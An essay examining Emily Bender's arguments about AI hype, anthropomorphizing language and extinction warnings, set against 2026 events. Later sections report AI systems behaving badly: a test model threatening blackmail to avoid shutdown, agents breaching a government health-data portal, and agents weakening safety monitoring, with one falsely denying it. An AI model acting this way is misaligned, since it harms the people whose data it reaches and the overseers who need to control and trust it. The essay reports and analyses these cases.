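Bender told KQED about two techniques that keep hype going. She calls one "citations to the future", which means excusing a product's faults by pointing to what a later version will do. She says nobody excuses a new car that gets 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will get 50. She overstates her case when she says that AI is the only technology people judge this way, since investors judge experimental drugs mostly by what they might do later. But a school or hospital signing a contract would do well to judge a product by what it does now, because it will have to use the version it buys.

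Promises about the future also make people afraid of missing it. On KQED, Hanna described AI hype as resting on the fear of missing out, felt by managers, teachers, students and workers in turn. Bender said the fear spreads inside companies when bosses who have heard that AI is the way of the future tell their staff to find uses for it. When people ask whether students will get left behind, she asks, "where is everybody going?" She doesn't see a brilliant future that the others are running towards, and she doesn't want one in which people interact with screens instead of each other. What she wants is a value judgement, which no test result could refute.

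The other technique is anthropomorphizing language, wording that describes software as if it thought, wanted or acted on its own. One of her examples is "AI needs lots and lots of data", which leaves out the people who are collecting the data because they want to build a system. In her article, she uses the example of Albania, whose prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide public tenders. She argues that ordinary automation would do if the decisions were purely mechanical, but she thinks it far more likely that they need judgement, in which case elected officials are avoiding a duty by handing it to software.

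Bender and Inie suggest describing what people use a system for and using words about thinking and feeling only for people. For example, "The AI assistant struggled with her accent" becomes "The transcription software made a lot of errors with her accent." The second sentence is better because it tells the reader what kind of software it was and what went wrong.

Other substitutions lose information. With their replacements, "I asked the chatbot about my rash and it hallucinated a treatment" becomes "I entered a question about my rash into a conversation simulator and got undesirable output." "Hallucinated" wrongly suggests perception, but it conveys that the treatment was made up. "Undesirable output" could also mean that the answer was rude. "The output named a treatment that doesn't exist" avoids both problems.

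They propose the term "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for an AI agent, which is a language model connected to other software so that it can book flights or make purchases. They like the gross acronym. But "unverified" doesn't suit a neutral description, because whether an agent has been verified should be checked in each case.

A third rewrite would change "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" to "A mathematician used Anthropic's language model to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis." The new version accurately restores the person but doesn't show how much of the proof came from the model.

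### What the 2026 record can settle

Bender thinks good answers can't show that a language model understands anything. But she also told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do", a claim about performance that can turn out to be false.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists AI's mathematical results of 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI followed in September with a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and in October with solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's models. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the proof's length at 17.4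 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The title mocks Bender's metaphor, but so many readers took it literally that Aaronson added a note explaining the irony.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), released the day the proof was announced, that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after several independent checks. The association's other complaint, which is closer to Bender's, is that AI companies use such milestones as publicity for the superintelligence they want to build. That may well be true, but an achievement used for publicity can still be real. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight, which they think this one doesn't. This is a reasonable view of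 what mathematics is for, but it doesn't make the result any less valid.

Scepticism about forecasts can also be wrong. The evening before Alpöge's announcement, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke up to the news the next day. One anecdote is weak evidence about forecasts in general, but anyone who concluded from Bender's car comparison that promises about later models were empty would have been wrong in this case.

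Her statement holds up better in business, at least on the evidence from 2025. Hanna told KQED about an MIT finding that 95% of companies hadn't really gained value from AI. Slow adoption could explain part of that, but those that bought the software to raise profits still hadn't got what they paid for. The figure predates the 2026 proofs, so it can't show how companies have done with the newer models.

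In February 2026, Kagan-Kans called Bender the person probably most responsible for the view of AI as autocomplete, and doubted that anyone could still defend it. Bender had already objected to this kind of criticism in January, in a post for the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter titled "Resistance Isn't Denialism", where she accused AI boosters of trying to erase the work of people who resist. The title's distinction is fair, since a patient can refuse the clinic's recorder while accepting that it writes decent notes. But "doesn't do what it's being sold to do" is a factual claim, and critics are entitled to check it. Bender does not seem to have commented publicly on the Riemann proof.

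Other critics of the industry no longer base their case on whether the systems work. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, not because it misdescribes the technology. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, think the issue is in what sense the systems work and who is worse off for it. Bender's questions about who benefits and who is harmed already raise similar concerns, and they would be worth asking even about a system that did everything its sellers promised.

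## Why she treats warnings of extinction as hype

Bender counts warnings of human extinction as AI hype, alongside promises that AI will cure diseases or replace teachers, because anyone who warns that a product could kill everybody is also claiming that it is extremely powerful. She says that optimists and pessimists start from the same beliefs, that the warnings help companies sell their products, and that they distract from harm happening now. She usually makes these points together, but each could be true without the others.

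### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute cited the parrots paper to support its March 2023 letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged" on Twitter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

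On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published a joint reply to the open letter calling for a pause on AI development. They agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who might live in the far future. They wanted the debate to address the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

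They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening. That was a little unfair, since the letter asked whether machines should fill information channels with propaganda and called for liability when AI causes harm. Gebru and colleagues had a stronger reply to the letter's talk of giving society time to "adapt" to the disruption AI will cause. They wrote that the race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". That was a good objection to this particular letter, because a six-month pause mostly changes the speed.

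### Two sides of the same coin

Bender and Hanna call people who expect AI to solve humanity's problems "boosters" and people who expect it to destroy humanity "doomers". Bender told KQED that both groups believe AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and that they differ only in the "twist at the end". The press, by contrast, tends to put them at opposite ends of a spectrum.

Hanna added that the two camps are often the same people or move in the same circles. Her example was *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. She said its lead author works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, the year before the scenario came out, after losing confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly. Many other people who worry about extinction do work at AI companies.

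Two opposed groups can share a belief that is true. Two engineers who disagree about whether a dam will hold both believe, correctly, that the dam exists. Bender needs to show that boosters and doomers are wrong about the technology, and comparing them to two sides of a coin doesn't help her do that.

In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (May 2026), Bender and Hanna and their guest, the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, discussed clips from a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted the week before. One panellist, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, said that companies were trying to reach superintelligence within a couple of years. He thought it might take five and would be surprised if it took 20. Bender said she would be surprised too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen!" She also noticed that he had gone from two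 years to "in our lifetimes" within a few minutes.

That was a fair criticism, although honest forecasters also give wide ranges when the evidence is thin. Just before giving those estimates, Krueger had said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate their research. Hanna called this "bullshit" and Bender said he was reciting *AI 2027*. Later evidence favors Krueger. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This makes it harder to claim without an argument that superintelligence will never arrive, though it doesn't establish when it might.

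The boosters treat AI's future as inevitable much more than the people on Sanders's panel do. Sanders complained that there had been no pause and no international treaty. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, hoped that public opposition would grow until countries could "change course". Neither position would make sense if they thought the outcome was fixed. Bender told KQED that the inevitability story is a bid to take away people's agency, "because the future is not written". She and Tegmark agree that the outcome is still open.

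She also objected to the treaty because, she said, governments make promises about their own actions in nuclear treaties, but in an AI treaty they would be promising to regulate private companies. Yet in 2024 she had cited the ozone hole to the Carnegie Council audience as a hopeful example of global regulation. In the ozone treaty, governments also promised to regulate private companies, by restricting chemicals those companies made.

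### A warning as an advertisement

Days after the pause letter, Bender told Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023) that talk of AI taking over the world was "a large distraction and a sales technique". She said that if a system might become a "world-ending monster", the company behind it must have built something very special. At the end of May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bender lists among her media appearances a BBC Radio 4 programme on AI and human extinction, broadcast two days later, and an August interview in the Dutch newspaper NRC, under a headline in which she calls the apocalyptic visions marketing.

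She made the same argument three years later, when Anthropic and its rivals were issuing warnings along with their products. She told BBC Future that this was "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the remark.

There is some evidence of mixed motives. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement while his company was selling ChatGPT. The Musk Foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Musk announced his own AI company less than four months after signing the institute's letter. Tegmark denied any commercial motive when Reuters asked.

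But a commercial motive doesn't settle whether a warning is right. A drug company may list side effects because its lawyers insist, but the side effects are still real. Many of the people who warn about extinction also have no AI to sell. Bengio made his name as an academic, and Sanders has spent his career criticizing large companies. Bender said Sanders had given in to the "siren call" of being the hero who saves humanity, but that is a guess about his character and has nothing to do with marketing. If we assume that everyone who gives a warning is selling something, vain or fooled, we would dismiss true warnings too.

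Events in the second half of 2026 were harder to explain as marketing. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. In November, Amodei proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training, though he still opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

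Bender does not seem to have commented on these calls. Judging by what she told BBC Future, she would probably treat them as more claims that the technology is powerful. The notes to a November episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 refer to "AI safety" "grifters", which suggests the same view, although the notes are not her words. People who take the risk seriously can reply that a company can look impressive without inviting the government to block its training runs. Sacks's suspicion is more plausible here than the advertising theory, because established companies can gain from rules that newcomers struggle to meet, though a rule that benefits Anthropic might still be a good one.

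### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

In an August 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender wrote that corporate labs "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They pointed to the "toothless" voluntary commitments that AI executives had made to President Biden that summer.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms or about benefits,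 and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

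| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28\* | | +0.25\* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18\* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. It narrowly missed significance after correction, and the effect did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

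This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least immediately afterwards. One blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treats it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a senator has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar distinction and concludes that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is still an open question.

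*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at the causal steps the argument needs. For example, extinction talk and investment in AI both rose after ChatGPT came out, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

Bender and Hanna's examples of distraction in government are weaker than they first seem. Their book opens with a 2023 Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Bender brought up the forums again in the Sanders episode to show that the Senate had not ignored the risk of catastrophe. She said that one of the nine forums had been entirely about it, which left eight for other subjects.

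Hanna's example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. She said attention to the bill had shut out policy on discrimination, labour and data transparency, and Bender agreed. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That month he also signed one law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and another requiring large providers to mark generated images, video and audio. Bender had asked for both kinds of rule. The bill may still have drawn some support away from other proposals, but it clearly didn't shut them all out.

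Hanna was annoyed that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. But Maréchal had attended a press conference he gave with union leaders a few weeks earlier, and she thought he was "really on point" apart from a few remarks about doom.

### Agents in other people's systems

Krueger told Sanders's audience that he feared losing control of agents, which companies design to act on their own, not of chatbots. Bender replied that connecting text-extruding machines to other software gets you "random actions taken in the world".

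Tegmark then told the story of an AI that learned it was about to be shut down, found evidence of an executive's affair in the company's email and threatened to expose him. Bender said that Anthropic had been doing "interactive fiction" with its model Claude, and that the model had produced a sequence of tokens, or pieces of words, that roughly matched that story. She was right that the scenario was invented, which Tegmark's phrase "in the experiment" hardly conveyed. But if a model connected to a working email account produced the same text, a real person would receive the threat, whether or not the model understood it.

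By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In two later cases, which ABC News covered, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so.

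Bender does not seem to have discussed these incidents in public either. Her earlier work suggests she would object to the phrase "an agent breached a portal", because OpenAI's staff built the software, connected it to the internet and ran it. Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023 that responsibility lies with the builders and never with the artefact. On that reading, the scandal is that a company got into a government health system and took months to admit it, which can be explained without assuming the software has a mind.

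Researchers who worry about extinction see the incidents as small examples of the behavior they had predicted, in which software pursues a task by means nobody asked for. Both readings can be right, because hers is better for deciding who should be held liable, while theirs is about why the incidents happened and whether they will get worse as the software improves. The breach is a long way from extinction, but it makes her line between real and imaginary harms harder to draw, because patients' data is the kind of thing she wants regulators to protect.

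In the Sanders episode, when Tegmark argued that the smartest species puts the others in cages, Bender replied that plenty of viruses and bacteria can "take us out". It was a good answer to Tegmark, but it also helps the other side. If something with no intelligence can kill people in large numbers, showing that a system doesn't understand anything won't show that it is safe.

### What she would rather discuss

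When KIRO 7 interviewed her in November 2026, Bender again asked regulators to look at present harms. Some of these harms have little to do with chatbots. She told the Carnegie Council about ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police. She said the company had never shown that the system works as advertised, and that it sends officers into a neighbourhood expecting to meet someone with a gun. The sellers say they want to reach people before they bleed to death, but she said that if so, they would send an ambulance.

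Her main worry about chatbots in 2023 was what she calls pollution of the information ecosystem. She told Marketplace that their output is "noninformation", and that it is more dangerous because it is plausible. She later gave the example of someone who searched Google for a prediction of when Mount Rainier, the volcano near Seattle, would erupt. The automatic summary repeated a local satire site's joke that it was unlikely to erupt in anyone's lifetime "except perhaps the very end". A reader who saw the link to the site would have known it was satire.

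Hanna and Bender wrote about the contractors who sort through traumatic material to make chatbots safer, and about employers who lay people off and then rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's work. Wright spent about nine minutes of his January 2026 interview on a claim his chapter list attributes to Bender, that AI won't take your job but will make it worse. That isn't always true. Bender told KQED that AI gives employers a useful excuse for layoffs they already wanted, and the people laid off still lose their jobs. But the point about job quality is easy to miss in forecasts that only count jobs.

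Bender said that companies put data centres where regulation is lax, which isn't necessarily where water and electricity are plentiful. Part of her environmental complaint is that users can't see how much energy and water a chatbot's answer uses. She would like them to see it, much as some airlines show a flight's emissions. She then noticed that she was making this a problem for individual consumers, and said that regulation should make the companies responsible for it.

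Bender wants fairly conventional rules. Companies should disclose their training data and how they tested their systems, and they should watermark synthetic media so that people can filter it out. They should also be liable for what their products produce: "If it outputs libel, OpenAI is liable". A Canadian tribunal took a step in this direction in 2024, when it made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Bender would extend liability to the company that made the model. Watermarks are the weakest item on her list, because rewording can remove them from text and people who run a downloaded model can leave them out.

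People can accept all of this without agreeing with her about extinction. The pause letter asked for watermarks and liability too, and a broad liability rule could cover the Medicare portal as well as a libel. The 2023 reply differs from the letter more over who should decide. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers, rather than leaving the decisions to academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley.

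### Ridicule and refusal

Bender also has advice for people who can't wait for regulators, part of which is to laugh at grand claims. "Ridicule as praxis", the title of the 404 Media episode, is Hanna's phrase. Bender told GeekWire that mocking such claims gets people into the habit of not accepting them and feels "empowering". She told KQED that she had met many people who were the only sceptic in their office and were relieved to find others.

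Ridicule works well against a bad argument that depends on the speaker's prestige, as Tegmark's argument about a trip to the zoo with his small son arguably did. It is less useful for telling bad arguments from decent ones. In the Sanders episode, Krueger's accurate remark about code was ridiculed in the same way as Tegmark's microphone technique.

Bender and Hanna also recommend "strategic refusal", which means saying no when a company wants your data or wants you to use its product. In August 2026, Bender announced a newsletter post she wrote with Decca Muldowney on moving from an "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" to firm resistance.

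The best objection to refusing AI entirely came from Bruce Barcott, an admirer who writes the newsletter AI Humanist and heard her lecture at the University of Washington in early 2026. He was grateful for her scepticism, but pointed out that she resists from the relative safety of a tenured professorship, while most people have to do what their boss says and he has to make a living as a writer. He also didn't want to stop learning about something he might need to use, shape or resist.

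Her advice in that lecture was milder than a ban. She told people to ask why they needed a product, and not to accept "because it's the future" as an answer. Employees can often do this without getting fired. For people who want to go further, she and Hanna recommend refusing together. GeekWire's article describes union contracts that require employers to tell staff about synthetic media and let them decline to work with it. Such contracts make refusal much safer, but only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union.
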